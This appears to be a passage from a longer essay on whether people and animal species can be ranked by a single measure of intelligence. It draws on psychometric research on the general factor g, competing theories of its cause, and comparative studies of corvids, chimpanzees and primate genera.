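Barack and Jaegle begin with a simple electrical circuit. A battery, a wire and a socket, properly connected, will light a bulb when someone screws one in. No one or two of these parts can do this without the rest, so the disposition to light bulbs belongs to all three together. They then apply the same test to a man with Alzheimer's disease. He can find a museum in Manhattan with a notebook, or more slowly without it by following the regular street grid, but in the woods without his phone he is lost. They conclude that the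 disposition to navigate belongs to the man with his notebook, or to the man in Manhattan, rather than to the man alone.

They take seriously an obvious objection to counting a street grid as part of whatever is intelligent. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but nobody thinks that carbon dioxide is part of the plant. In response, they propose to leave out anything that the agent needs for every type of task. The man needs oxygen to navigate, but he also needs it to play tennis or do maths, so oxygen doesn't count. A street grid counts because it helps with only some tasks. They admit that this rule won't settle every case.

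By this rule, a school child's pencil is part of the system that does the written division, so the comparison is between a child with a pencil and a child at a stall. Barack and Jaegle also argue that intelligence is incommensurable, meaning that any measure of it is relative to an agent and a context. But they allow comparisons once someone has fixed the task and a way of measuring success. The Indian study meets that condition, because both groups got similar problems under the same limits.

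One problem with the view that intelligence belongs to an agent in a context is that every small change of context seems to create a new bearer of intelligence. A girl selling onions in the morning would be a different bearer from the same girl in the evening, so nobody could say that she had improved.

Barack and Jaegle answer with an analogy from curve fitting. In the equation y = mx + b, the variables x and y change as you move along a line, while changing either parameter, m or b, gives you a different line. Some features of a context are like x and can change while the agent-in-context stays the same. Others are like m, and changing them produces a new agent-in-context. But Barack and Jaegle decline to say which features are which, and they accept that their view is compatible with treating every feature as a parameter. Their answer shows that the view doesn't force us to multiply bearers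 without end, but it leaves open which changes in context produce a new bearer.

Test results could help researchers decide which situations count as separate contexts. If market children beat school children on market problems both in the morning and in the evening, this comparison does not need to separate the two times of day. Working with and without paper might need to be separate contexts, since taking paper away could change which group does better. Researchers could check such features one at a time and split a context only where the order changes.

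Most of the disagreement over whether to rank people or people in settings is about how to record the same scores. One child's scores at a market stall and on paper form a single profile if we attach them to the child, and two separate results if we attach them to the child in each setting. Barack and Jaegle themselves describe moving one agent between contexts and watching its performance change, which makes sense only if something about the agent stays the same when it moves.

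What to rank depends on the decision, as it did for the courier firm and the archive. A stallholder who wants help tomorrow should compare how children perform at a stall today. A teacher choosing pupils for a two-year course needs to know how much each child would learn in a classroom, and a child who has had little good teaching may learn far more there than today's written score suggests.

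## Human test batteries and the general factor

Practice was enough to reverse the ranking of the market children and the school children. People who take the same tests might also change rank from one test to the next, and psychologists have more than a century of data on how often they do. A test battery is a set of tests that one person takes in turn, such as vocabulary, mental arithmetic and mentally rotating shapes. Each test is a small scenario, so a battery produces a profile for everyone who takes it.

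People who score above average on one mental test tend to score above average on the others, even when the tests look unrelated. Psychologists call this pattern, in which scores on different tests all correlate positively, the positive manifold. Kovacs and Conway (2016) write in *Process Overlap Theory* that hundreds of studies have found it and that it may be the most replicated result in all of psychology.

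### From school marks to g

The English psychologist Charles Spearman described the pattern in 1904, having found it in children's results in school subjects and in their ability to tell musical pitches apart. *g factor psychometrics*, an online reference article on doc.surf, gives his correlations and each subject's loading on a general factor.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Loading on g |
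|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | | | | | 0.958 |
| French | 0.83 | – | | | | 0.882 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | | | 0.803 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | | 0.750 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.673 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.646 |

The last column comes from factor analysis, a method for summarising many correlations with a few numbers. Spearman's version assumes that each result has two parts, one that depends on a general factor, which he called g, and one specific to the subject. A subject's loading is its correlation with g. If nothing except g links two subjects, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. The product is 0.84 for Classics and French, and the observed correlation is 0.83. The corresponding figures are 0.43 and 0.40 for pitch and music, and 0.60 and 0.64 for English and maths. The six loadings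 therefore come close to reproducing the fifteen correlations.

Squaring a loading gives the share of the variance (the spread of scores between people) that g accounts for. In Spearman's data, g accounts for 92% of the variance in Classics and 42% in music.

Later data fit a single factor less neatly. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for example, correlate more strongly with each other than with mental rotation. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a set of unrelated "primary mental abilities" in place of g, but these proved to correlate with one another, which brought back a general factor at a higher level. In 1993 John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets and produced the hierarchy that most psychologists now accept. *Intelligence in Multiple Dimensions* (Geary, 2025) illustrates this hierarchy using mathematics, with narrow abilities such as arithmetic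 and geometry at the bottom, a broad mathematical ability above them, and general ability at the top.

According to Kovacs and Conway, the general factor, g, usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in a diverse set of tests. If the share is 45%, two typical tests correlate at about 0.45, so they put about 65% of pairs of people in the same order. A typical test correlates with g at about 0.67, so the two agree on the order of about 73% of pairs. Ranking people by g therefore predicts their order on a test better than ranking them by one other test does, but it still gets more than a quarter of pairs wrong.

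Kovacs and Conway point out that whenever all the correlations between tests are positive, a pattern called the positive manifold, factor analysis must produce a general factor (g) that correlates positively with every test. Mathematicians have proved this, so finding g in the data adds no information beyond the positive manifold, and a theory needs to explain why the correlations are positive.

### Do different batteries rank people alike?

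If g changed with the choice of tests, each battery would produce a different ranking of people. In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) checked whether g changed in this way, using 436 adults aged 18 to 79 from the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart. Most were twins who had grown up in different families, or the twins' spouses and relatives. During a week of assessments, they took 42 tests from three batteries that different groups of psychologists had built.

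The first battery had 14 tests and emphasised reasoning and verbal knowledge. The second had 17 and emphasised patterns and shapes. The third was the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, an IQ test with 11 parts in which people mostly give their own answers instead of choosing from a list. No task appeared in more than one battery. The researchers extracted a separate g from each battery and found that the three correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. The correlations stayed that high when the researchers changed how individual tests were allowed to relate to the narrower abilities. *Still just 1 g* (2008) replicated the finding with five batteries.

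These correlations are between latent factors, which are estimates of what a battery's tests have in common once the model has removed everything else. People receive total scores, which also reflect luck and whatever is peculiar to each test, so two batteries can measure the same g almost perfectly and still give one person noticeably different scores. Johnson and colleagues report loadings that run from 0.31 for tracing a path through a grid of dots to 0.85 for working out relationships in a family tree. If only g links the two batteries, these loadings imply a correlation of about 0.89 between people's totals on the first battery and their totals on the Wechsler scale. The two totals would then rank roughly 15% of pairs of people in opposite orders, and about one person in six would get IQs that differ by more than ten points. This is only a rough estimate, because shared verbal and numerical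 content would bring the totals closer together.

The choice of weights matters much less here than it did for the courier firm. Malcolm Ree and James Earles calculated people's g scores from one set of tests in several different ways, and the results correlated at 0.930 to 0.999. Under the normal model, this means that any two methods ranked 88% to 99% of pairs of people in the same order. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to a theorem that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1938. When many scores correlate positively and the weights are all positive, two weighted sums of the scores correlate at close to 1, because giving one test more weight mostly gives more weight to what it shares with the rest. The ranking is therefore robust for a mathematical reason, and its robustness is not evidence about how minds work.

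Most of this research tested people in Western countries. Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, searched for existing test data from non-industrialised countries and found 97 samples, with 52,340 people in total. They chose their method of counting factors before they saw the data. They found a single factor in 71 samples. In 23 of the other 26, they found several factors that themselves shared one general factor. On average, the first factor accounted for 45.9% of the variance, which is similar to the figure in Western samples. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* covers 217 adults in Ecuador who took 11 tests, and all 55 correlations between the tests were positive.

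In Hypothesis' *38 Matching Annotations* (2019), Warne comments that the most persuasive evidence in his paper is that g also appeared in nearly all the samples from researchers who doubt that it exists or matters in non-Western cultures, such as Sternberg. The samples were often small, though, with a median of 170 people, and most consisted mainly of children. The paper also warns against using the results to compare levels of ability between societies, because nobody had shown that the tests work the same way in each. The findings therefore support ranking people within a society, but not across societies.

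### A single cause

Spearman thought that people differ in something like mental energy, which every task uses. Later researchers have proposed other candidates, including mental processing speed, working memory capacity (how much information a person can hold in mind while using it), and brain size or efficiency. On this view, someone with more of the underlying factor has an advantage on every task, so the correlations between tests are all positive, and a ranking by g should carry over to almost any new task that takes thought.

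Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, accept that several proposed causes of g matter but note that psychologists have not agreed on any of them as the cause. Kovacs and Conway give the example of the condition of the brain's white matter, the wiring that connects its regions. It looks promising, but explains only about 10% of the differences between people in g.

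They also object to treating g as an ability that a person uses. Suppose John does well on both vocabulary and mental rotation. If he used one ability for both, a brain injury could not impair one and spare the other, yet some injuries do. Supporters of g can answer that such injuries affect the narrower abilities lower in the hierarchy. Some supporters never claimed that g was an ability. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, one of its leading defenders, wrote that you could discover a mental process by watching one person, but a factor only by comparing several. Kovacs and Conway take this further, arguing that the last survivor of a meteor strike could still think but would not have g, because there would be nobody to differ from.

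### Thomson's 100 elements

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed that a general factor can appear without any general ability. He supposed that the mind contains many small independent elements and that each test draws on a sample of them.

Take a mind with 100 elements. They are independent, so being strong in one says nothing about how strong a person is in another. The first test draws on 60 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 60. The second test draws its own 60. Each element in the first test has a 60% chance of appearing in the second, so on average the two tests share 36. When elements are independent and vary equally between people, the correlation between two such sums is the number of shared elements divided by the number in each test:

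correlation = 36/60 = 0.6.

The overlap varies by chance, but nearly every pair of tests will correlate between 0.5 and 0.7. Because all the correlations are positive, factor analysis will produce a g that accounts for about 60% of the variance, and each test will have a loading of about 0.77. In this model, g is the total of a person's strengths in all 100 elements. A ranking by that total would agree with a ranking by any single test on about 78% of pairs of people.

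Thomson's model can also explain what Johnson and colleagues found. If every test draws at random from one pool, tests in different batteries overlap as much as tests in the same battery, and the batteries' general factors will correlate at almost exactly 1. Kovacs and Conway cite a proof by David Bartholomew, Ian Deary and Martin Lawn that no statistical method can distinguish a sampling model from a single-cause model.

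Thomson starts from premises very similar to those of the situational argument: the mind consists of separate traits, and different tasks call for different combinations of them. A useful ranking still follows, so these premises alone do not rule one out.

The result depends on how much the combinations overlap. On average, the correlation between two tests equals the share of the pool that each test uses. If each test used only 5 of the 100 elements, the correlation would average 0.05 and the concordance rate would be about 52%, barely better than a coin toss. The situational argument is therefore strongest when each scenario depends on one or two traits of its own. The argument also includes the point that some scenarios need several traits together, but this weakens it if the traits come from a common pool, because scenarios that need many of the same traits will rank people in much the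 same way.

Van der Maas and colleagues summarise three objections that Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised to sampling theory. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although they should draw on few elements. Second, some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, while two that look alike, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage sometimes causes a very specific impairment, although losing elements that most tests use should lower most scores. Kovacs and Conway use the same kind of evidence as this third objection to argue against a single general ability. It seems to count against any theory that explains test performance entirely by one resource or one thoroughly mixed pool of elements.

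### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues compare the mind to a lake. Suppose ecologists measured many lakes and found that those with cleaner water also had more fish and more kinds of plants. The ecologists would not need to look for a general factor of lakes, because the parts of an ecosystem affect one another. Mental abilities may do the same as a child develops. A better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, for example, and good strategies make better use of memory. The researchers call this explanation mutualism and write it as an equation borrowed from population biology:

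dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ sets how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach without help. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum covers all the other abilities. Without the second term, growth slows down as xᵢ approaches Kᵢ and stops there. With it, growth stops at a higher level:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

A case with two abilities shows where the correlation comes from. Suppose each ability helps the other grow with a strength of 0.3. A child whose limits are 10 and 4 will end up with levels of 12.3 and 7.7, so the stronger ability raises the weaker one by more than it is raised in return. If the two limits are independent across children and vary equally, the final levels will correlate at 0.55, and a general factor will have emerged that was absent at the start.

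The mutualism model still produces a positive manifold if some abilities have no effect on each other, or even if they compete, as when hours of chess practice leave no time to become an expert in something else. The best evidence for the model would come from experiments that train one ability and measure whether others grow. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) conclude in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* that if mutualism is true, g is an index with no causal role and searching for it in genes or the brain is useless.

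### A few processes that many tests need

In Thomson's model, each test draws on a random sample of elements. In Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory, tests draw on executive processes far more often than on others. Executive processes control attention, keep a goal in mind and shut out distractions. Verbal, spatial and numerical tests all require them, but each kind of test also requires processes of its own.

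The theory grew out of research on memory. In a simple span test, people repeat a list of words or digits. In a complex one, they must also do another task between items, such as reading sentences aloud while remembering the last word of each. Scores on verbal and spatial versions correlate much more strongly for complex tests than for simple ones. The added task apparently uses processes that don't depend on the content.

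A simplified example shows how this produces both a general factor and groups of similar tests. Suppose each test uses ten equally important processes, five executive and five specific. A verbal test and a spatial test that share only the five executive processes will correlate at 0.5. Two verbal tests that also share three verbal processes will correlate at 0.8. Burgoyne (2022) gives the same explanation for the clusters that factor analysis finds. Kovacs and Conway also simulated test scores from their theory without including any single general ability, and a model with a general factor at the top fitted the data.

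The theory also fits a result about reaction times. In a study by Gerald Larson and David Alderton, people's slowest responses correlated with g almost twice as strongly as their fastest ones. Lapses of attention explain this better than raw mental speed does. If g mostly reflected speed, the fastest responses should have correlated with it at least as strongly as the slowest.

But if nearly every test needs the same few executive processes, those processes start to look like a general ability with several parts. A supporter of g made a similar argument in *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016). Kovacs and Conway had already answered that research has found several executive processes, whose measures often correlate only weakly. In a 2019 article, they redefined IQ as an index of specific abilities. Such an index resembles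 a price index, which summarises changes in prices without causing them.

You can rank people by g whether it is an ability or only an index, so the dispute over its causes doesn't change existing rankings. It does affect what to expect in scenarios that nobody has tested yet. If g has a single cause that all thinking depends on, a ranking by IQ should extend to nearly every scenario. If process overlap theory is right, the ranking should work well for tasks that demand controlled attention and less well for tasks that people can do by routine. Under mutualism, the ranking depends on which abilities helped each other develop, and a different upbringing might produce a different pattern.

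### Recent proposals about what g is

The latest work to add to the list of candidates is *More than "just 1 g"?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026). It starts from a puzzle about fluid ability (solving new problems) and crystallised ability (using what a person already knows). When researchers group tests by ability, the fluid group matches g almost perfectly, but among single tests, those of knowledge have the highest loadings on g. Kaufman (2012) found both patterns in two large American samples of children and teenagers. In the data of Johnson and colleagues, too, the three vocabulary tests had loadings of 0.81 or 0.82, while Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning, had a loading of only 0.67.

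Sarraf and colleagues suggest there are two general factors. One is a real cause, which they link to fluid ability and which any single reasoning test captures only in part. The other is an index that sums up the many systems people use to acquire and keep knowledge. In support, they report that knowledge tests form a more tightly connected network than reasoning tests. They also combined four large genetic studies and found signs of a second general source of correlation among the tests, though they call it weak. If they are right, one IQ score mixes two rankings. Two people with the same score could differ in how well they reason about new problems and how much they have learned, which could matter to an employer. So far this is one group's proposal, and it needs independent tests.

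Geary starts from the brain networks behind particular abilities, especially one that supports fluid reasoning and another that people use to imagine themselves in other situations. He thinks the general factor, g, may just summarize differences at several levels, from whole networks down to the connections between cells. In that case, he writes, people could reach similar g scores with different strengths and weaknesses.

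### Uneven profiles

Even people with high g score unevenly across tests. If eleven tests all correlate with one another at 0.45, about what g's usual share of the variance implies, then under a normal model the average gap between a person's best and worst results is about 2.4 standard deviations, or 35 points on the IQ scale. Some of that gap is luck on the day, but much of it reflects real differences between the person's abilities. Johnson and colleagues stress that the abilities g leaves out are not noise, since different batteries detect many of the same ones and can measure them about as reliably as g.

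Dominance between people is therefore uncommon, though much more common than it would be without the positive manifold. Suppose two people drawn at random take the same eleven tests. If the tests were uncorrelated, one person would outscore the other on all eleven in about one pair in a thousand. With correlations of 0.45, this happens in about one pair in seven. Dominance becomes rarer as tests are added, and with 42 such tests it would occur in only about 3% of pairs. An employer can use IQ scores to judge which candidate is likely to do better on a mixture of tasks, but a higher score rarely guarantees that the candidate is better at all of them.

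Reversals are also more common among able people. Spearman noticed in the 1920s that g accounts for less of the variance at high levels of ability than at low ones, and later studies have supported him. Kovacs and Conway report that g also explains less in countries with higher average scores, and that it has explained less over time as scores have risen. If the correlation between two tests fell from 0.5 in one group to 0.3 in a more able one, the concordance rate would fall from 67% to 60%. A single total therefore works least well for ranking able people, such as applicants to a selective university.

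Comparisons between generations show more clearly that the abilities can change separately. According to Kovacs and Conway, scores on Raven's matrices have risen by as much as 15 IQ points per generation, while vocabulary and mental arithmetic have gained only 2 or 3 points in half a century. An average young adult might score far higher on Raven's matrices than an average grandparent did at the same age, but barely higher on vocabulary or arithmetic. Some supporters of g argue that these gains lie outside g, which others dispute, but in either case the gap between generations depends heavily on the test.

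### Gardner and the abilities that batteries leave out

The best-known case against ranking people on one scale is the American psychologist Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences. He proposed eight: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic (skill in using the body), interpersonal (understanding others), intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and naturalist (recognising plants, animals and other things in nature). If these were independent, we could not predict someone's mathematical ability from how well they write, and a single ranking would predict most of their abilities no better than chance.

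Researchers have good tests of language, logic, mathematics and spatial skill, and scores on these tests all correlate positively (the positive manifold). Music seems to fit this pattern too, at least among Spearman's pupils, whose musical results correlated at 0.63 with Classics and 0.51 with maths. These correlations do not make Gardner's intelligences a single ability, any more than they made Thomson's elements one. But strengths in these fields tend to go together, so Gardner's theory gives no good reason to expect a ranking by g to fail there.

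Other parts of the theory have avoided this problem mainly because there is no good test for them. Psychologists have no agreed way to score how well people understand themselves, so nobody can say how a ranking by self-knowledge would compare with one by IQ. Gardner could be right that self-knowledge is a separate intelligence, and the positive manifold is no evidence against him until somebody measures it.

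The standard batteries sample a narrower range of scenarios than their length suggests. To save time, the Minnesota study omitted a test of social perception from one battery and tests of originality, drawing, aiming and hearing from another. Johnson and colleagues also dropped a test of aesthetic judgement because they did not consider it directly relevant to cognitive ability. Their three general factors agreed almost perfectly across 42 tests, but this doesn't show how well the factors would have predicted scores on the omitted tests. A narrow battery can also make g look stronger than it is. In one sample from Warne and Burningham's collection, the first factor accounted for 86.3% of the variance. Warne attributes this to a battery of only four tests, three of them written tests of verbal content.

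Kovacs and Conway reject some critics' suspicion that the positive manifold is an artefact of test makers discarding any test that doesn't correlate with the others. The memory tests behind their own theory are good evidence for their view. Psychologists designed those tests to fit a theory of memory and never required them to correlate with one another, yet they do.

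## Ranking species: food-storing birds and apes

IQ tests compare members of a single species. If traits evolved to meet particular challenges, rankings should change far more from one situation to another when we compare different species, whose ancestors lived in different ways for millions of years. Animals that hide food for the winter are a good test of this, because biologists can predict which species needs a given trait most.

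### Birds that live on buried seeds

Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow, lives high in the mountains of western North America. One bird can bury up to 33,000 pine seeds in an autumn, and it eats little else all winter. In *Linking Life Zones, Life History Traits, Ecology, and Spatial Cognition*, Balda and Kamil compare it with three jay species from the San Francisco Peaks in Arizona. The pinyon jay also depends heavily on buried seeds. The western scrub jay and the Mexican jay live lower down, where winters are mild, and depend on them less. A nutcracker can carry up to 95 seeds in a pouch under its tongue, while a scrub jay has no pouch and can carry only three to five.

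Balda and Kamil predicted that nutcrackers and pinyon jays would have better spatial memory than scrub jays. They let birds bury seeds in sand-filled holes in the floor of a room, swept away the signs of digging, and brought the birds back a week later. Nutcrackers and pinyon jays found their seeds more accurately than scrub jays did. But the pinyon jays had put their seeds close together, so they might have been searching one small patch instead of remembering each place. A later experiment prevented this by spacing the holes widely and then making each seed's hole one of four open holes. The pinyon jays tried an average of about 0.75 wrong holes before finding the seed, whereas guessing would have averaged 1.5.

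Memory for one's own seeds could be a very narrow skill, so Kamil, Balda and Olson (1994), in *Performance of Four Seed-Caching Corvid Species in the Radial-Arm Maze Analog*, tested six birds from each of four species on a different task. Each bird ate the food in four holes and left the room for five minutes. It then returned to eight open holes and had to choose the four it had not emptied. All four species began at about the same level, but nutcrackers and pinyon jays learned faster and became more accurate than the other two.

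Balda and Kamil also describe two tests that differed only in what the bird had to remember. In the first, a bird pecked a red or green spot on a screen, went to the other end of the box to peck a light, then came back to choose between red and green. It got food for picking the colour it had not just seen. Each right answer lengthened the delay before the choice by 0.1 seconds and each wrong one shortened it by 0.2, so the delay settled where the bird was right two-thirds of the time. The four species did not differ significantly. When the same birds had to remember the spot's position instead of its colour, nutcrackers did far better than all three jay species.

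Balda and Kamil conclude that general intelligence can't explain the nutcrackers' advantage, since a generally more intelligent bird should have done better on colour too. This is a good argument against the idea that nutcrackers are just better at laboratory tests in general, but an experiment on a few birds could easily miss a small general difference.

Nutcrackers did worse than other species on some tasks. Pinyon jays and Mexican jays, which live in flocks, could find seeds they had watched another bird hide, but nutcrackers, which are less social, could not. *A comparison of four corvid species* (Gould-Beierle, 2000) used another radial maze and found that pinyon jays and scrub jays did better than both jackdaws, which don't store food, and nutcrackers. *The fine-grained spatial abilities of three seed-caching corvids* (Gibson and Kamil, 2005) tested how precisely birds judged the distance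 between two landmarks on a screen, and the jays again did better.

| Task | Ahead | Behind |
|---|---|---|
| Finding their own seeds after a week | Nutcracker, pinyon jay | Scrub jay |
| Finding their own seeds after 10 to 250 days | Nutcracker, pinyon jay | Scrub jay, Mexican jay |
| Learning to avoid emptied holes (1994 maze) | Nutcracker, pinyon jay | Scrub jay, Mexican jay |
| Remembering a position on a screen | Nutcracker | All three jays |
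| Remembering a colour on a screen | No significant difference | – |
| Finding seeds that another bird hid | Pinyon jay, Mexican jay | Nutcracker |
| Remembering places in the 2000 maze | Pinyon jay, scrub jay | Nutcracker, jackdaw |
| Judging distance between landmarks | Pinyon jay, scrub jay | Nutcracker |

No single ranking of these species holds on every test. The nutcracker did better than the scrub jay on some tests and worse on others, as the situational argument predicts. But the pinyon jay never did significantly worse than the scrub jay, and it was clearly better at finding its own seeds, so on these tests it ranks above the scrub jay.

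Some results don't fit the birds' ways of life. If a species has to remember places for months, its advantage should grow as the wait gets longer. When Kamil and colleagues varied the wait at random in their maze, the species differed after 5 and 60 minutes but not after three or five hours. Olson had found the opposite in a test on a screen, where nutcrackers and scrub jays performed similarly after short delays but differed after long ones. Kamil and colleagues suggest that remembering a place takes several stages, such as noticing it, storing it and retrieving it, and that different tasks strain different stages most. If so, spatial memory is itself several traits, which would support the situational argument. But if researchers can propose a new trait after every surprise, they can't use the argument to predict anything.

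The experiments also can't separate the effects of evolution from those of practice. All 24 birds in the 1994 maze grew up in the wild, and the nutcrackers may have had more practice at remembering places, just as the market children had more practice at mental sums. Nutcrackers have the largest hippocampus of the four species relative to the rest of the forebrain, but practice might explain that too, since the London taxi drivers' brains changed with use.

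### A chimpanzee against university students

In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Inoue and Matsuzawa reported a reversal that seemed more surprising because the task used written numbers. Five numerals appeared at random places on a touch screen and were soon covered by white squares. The player then had to touch the squares in numerical order. Guessing would succeed on average once in 120 tries.

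A young chimpanzee called Ayumu got about 79% of trials right when the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds, which is too short to move your eyes around the screen. He did about as well at 210 milliseconds as at 650. Nine university students got worse as the time got shorter, and Ayumu did significantly better than they did at 430 and 210 milliseconds. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults.

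But Ayumu had practised the task for many sessions, and the students had not practised it. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, trained two people, who then matched his accuracy. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two university students, who did substantially better than he had. Results from two people are enough to show that human memory can do this, but they don't show how well an average person would do after training. Matsuzawa has also reported chimpanzees getting 80% of trials right with eight numerals at the same speed, whereas Silberberg and Kearns tested people with only five.

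Equal practice is hard to define here. Ayumu started learning the order of the numerals when he was four and began the covered version at about five. The students had used numerals since early childhood, but never in this way. In Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown*, the psychologist Sally Boysen suggests that people's knowledge of counting may slow them down. If so, practice can apparently overcome this slowing.

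Ayumu is also only one chimpanzee, and he was the best of the three young ones in the study. His mother, Ai, had learned numerals long before he was born but scored below the students' average. Chimpanzees also varied a lot on another memory task, in which they had to avoid boxes they had already searched. According to The Conversation's *Chimpanzees working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, the best performers remembered at least four items, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven. Ayumu's score refutes the claim that every human outdoes every chimpanzee on every mental task, but it doesn't show that chimpanzees as a species have better memories than humans.

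### Why species don't form a ladder

People have arranged animals on a ladder since ancient times, with fish near the bottom, then reptiles, then mammals such as rats and cats, then monkeys, and humans at the top. William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked this habit in *Scala naturae: Why There Is No Theory in Comparative Psychology* (1969). Psychologists of the time compared animals such as rats, cats and monkeys, and treated the results as stages in the evolution of intelligence. But monkeys did not descend from cats, or cats from rats. All three are living species on separate branches, and each has kept evolving since the branches split.

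If monkeys learn a task faster than cats, and cats faster than rats, you can't conclude that learning improved in that order over time. Their common ancestor might have been slower than all of them, or rats might have lost an ability that ancestor had. To find out, you would need to compare many related species and use the shape of their family tree to work out what their ancestors were probably like.

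This objection refutes the ladder as an account of evolutionary history, but it doesn't rule out ranking species by their scores. Cousins can be ranked by height even though none of them descends from another. Whether some species do better than others across many tasks is still an open question, and answering it requires data.

### Ranking primates across many tasks

Robert Deaner, Carel van Schaik and Valen Johnson looked for such data in *Do Some Taxa Have Better Domain-General Cognition than Others?* (2006). They collected published experiments on nonhuman primates and sorted them into nine kinds of task. In one kind, an animal had to use a tool to get food. In another, it had to notice that the reward had moved to a different object and switch to that object.

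The studies measured success in different ways, such as the number of errors or the trials an animal needed, so the researchers couldn't average the scores. Instead, they used the order in which primate genera ranked within each study. A genus is a set of closely related species, such as the macaques. The researchers' statistical model gives each genus an overall level, allows its performance on a particular kind of task to be above or below that level, and finds the levels that best fit the rankings from all the studies. Chess ratings can similarly compare two players who have never met, if both have played some of the same opponents.

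Primate genera differed in overall performance, and great apes did significantly better than other primates. If primate minds were sets of narrow specialisms, some genera should have done unusually well on particular kinds of task, but the researchers found no good evidence of that.

The great apes' lead is the most reliable part of this ranking. Most genera appeared in only some of the experiments, so two genera ranked next to each other may never have been tested together, and one new study could reverse their order. The patchy data also make it easy to miss a genus's real strength in one kind of task. The tasks were laboratory problems about objects and hidden food, so the ranking is weak evidence of how well a genus handles social life.

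Still, the findings of Deaner and colleagues are evidence against a strong form of the situational argument. The nutcracker researchers found one specialism using tasks chosen to reveal it. Deaner and colleagues pooled tasks that other people had designed for many purposes, and the same genera tended to do well. A single number therefore helps predict how one primate genus will do against another.

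### Differences between species and between individuals

None of this shows that a chimpanzee who is good at one task will be good at the next. Two imaginary species could have the same number of animals, with the first averaging three points more than the second on each of two tasks and a standard deviation of 1 within each species. Scores on the two tasks could still be unrelated among members of the same species.

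Across all the animals, scores on the two tasks correlate at 0.69, which looks like strong evidence of a general ability. When two animals come from different species, the one that scores higher on one task also scores higher on the other about 97% of the time. When they come from the same species, this happens 50% of the time, no better than chance. A ranking of species can therefore be very reliable even when the same tasks provide no useful ranking of individuals within a species.

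Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik distinguish a general factor among individuals (g) from one among species (G) in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017), a review of the animal research. In their view, studies of rodents and primates are consistent with g in animals, but researchers should not call it general intelligence until they have shown that it behaves that way. For instance, *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* describes a general factor in dogs as so far only a statistical construct, and the researchers tested whether it is related to a dog's readiness to explore.

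The journal printed 28 commentaries with the review. Several critics repeated Thomson's point that positive correlations don't require a general ability. Jayden van Horik and Stephen Lea pointed out that many animal tests require the animal to learn by trial and error which colour or place brings food. An animal that is quick at this kind of learning will do well on all of them. The battery would then be several versions of one scenario, even if the researchers gave the tests different names, such as "memory" and "self-control".

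### How strongly do animals' scores agree?

According to *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, researchers have reported general factors in animals that explain 30% to 60% of the variance. This seems similar to the 40% to 50% in people. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* gives 38% to 43% for mice on a battery of five learning tasks.

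These percentages are less impressive than they look, because short batteries inflate them. Many researchers use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. With five tests, the first component must account for at least 20% of the variance, even if no two tests are related. If there are k tests and the first component has a share s, the average correlation between tests can't be higher than

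(ks − 1)/(k − 1).

If the mouse figures come from this method, an s of 0.38 to 0.43 means the average correlation is at most 0.23 to 0.29. Two tasks with that correlation would have a concordance rate of at most 57% to 59%, compared with about 65% for a typical pair of human tests.

In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) combined 555 correlations directly instead of using factors. The average correlation was 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.087 to 0.287. Under the normal model, this gives a concordance rate of about 56% (range 53% to 59%), slightly above the 50% expected by chance. They also warn that reducing many scores to one factor can produce spurious results when done incorrectly.

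The true link may be stronger than the measured one. Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023), in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, point out that imprecise tests could produce low correlations, and that researchers usually don't know how precise their animal tests are. If only half the variance on each test would repeat on a second testing, a true correlation of 0.37 would be measured as 0.185. A correlation of 0.37 corresponds to a concordance rate of 62%, not far below the human figure. So it is unclear how much of the difference between people and other animals is real.

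Small samples add to the uncertainty. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, reports that 8, 6 and 12 out of 15 correlations were below 0.25 in three earlier studies that looked for a general factor. Such studies typically had fewer than 20 animals, and in a group that small, chance alone often produces a correlation of 0.25 or more, positive or negative.

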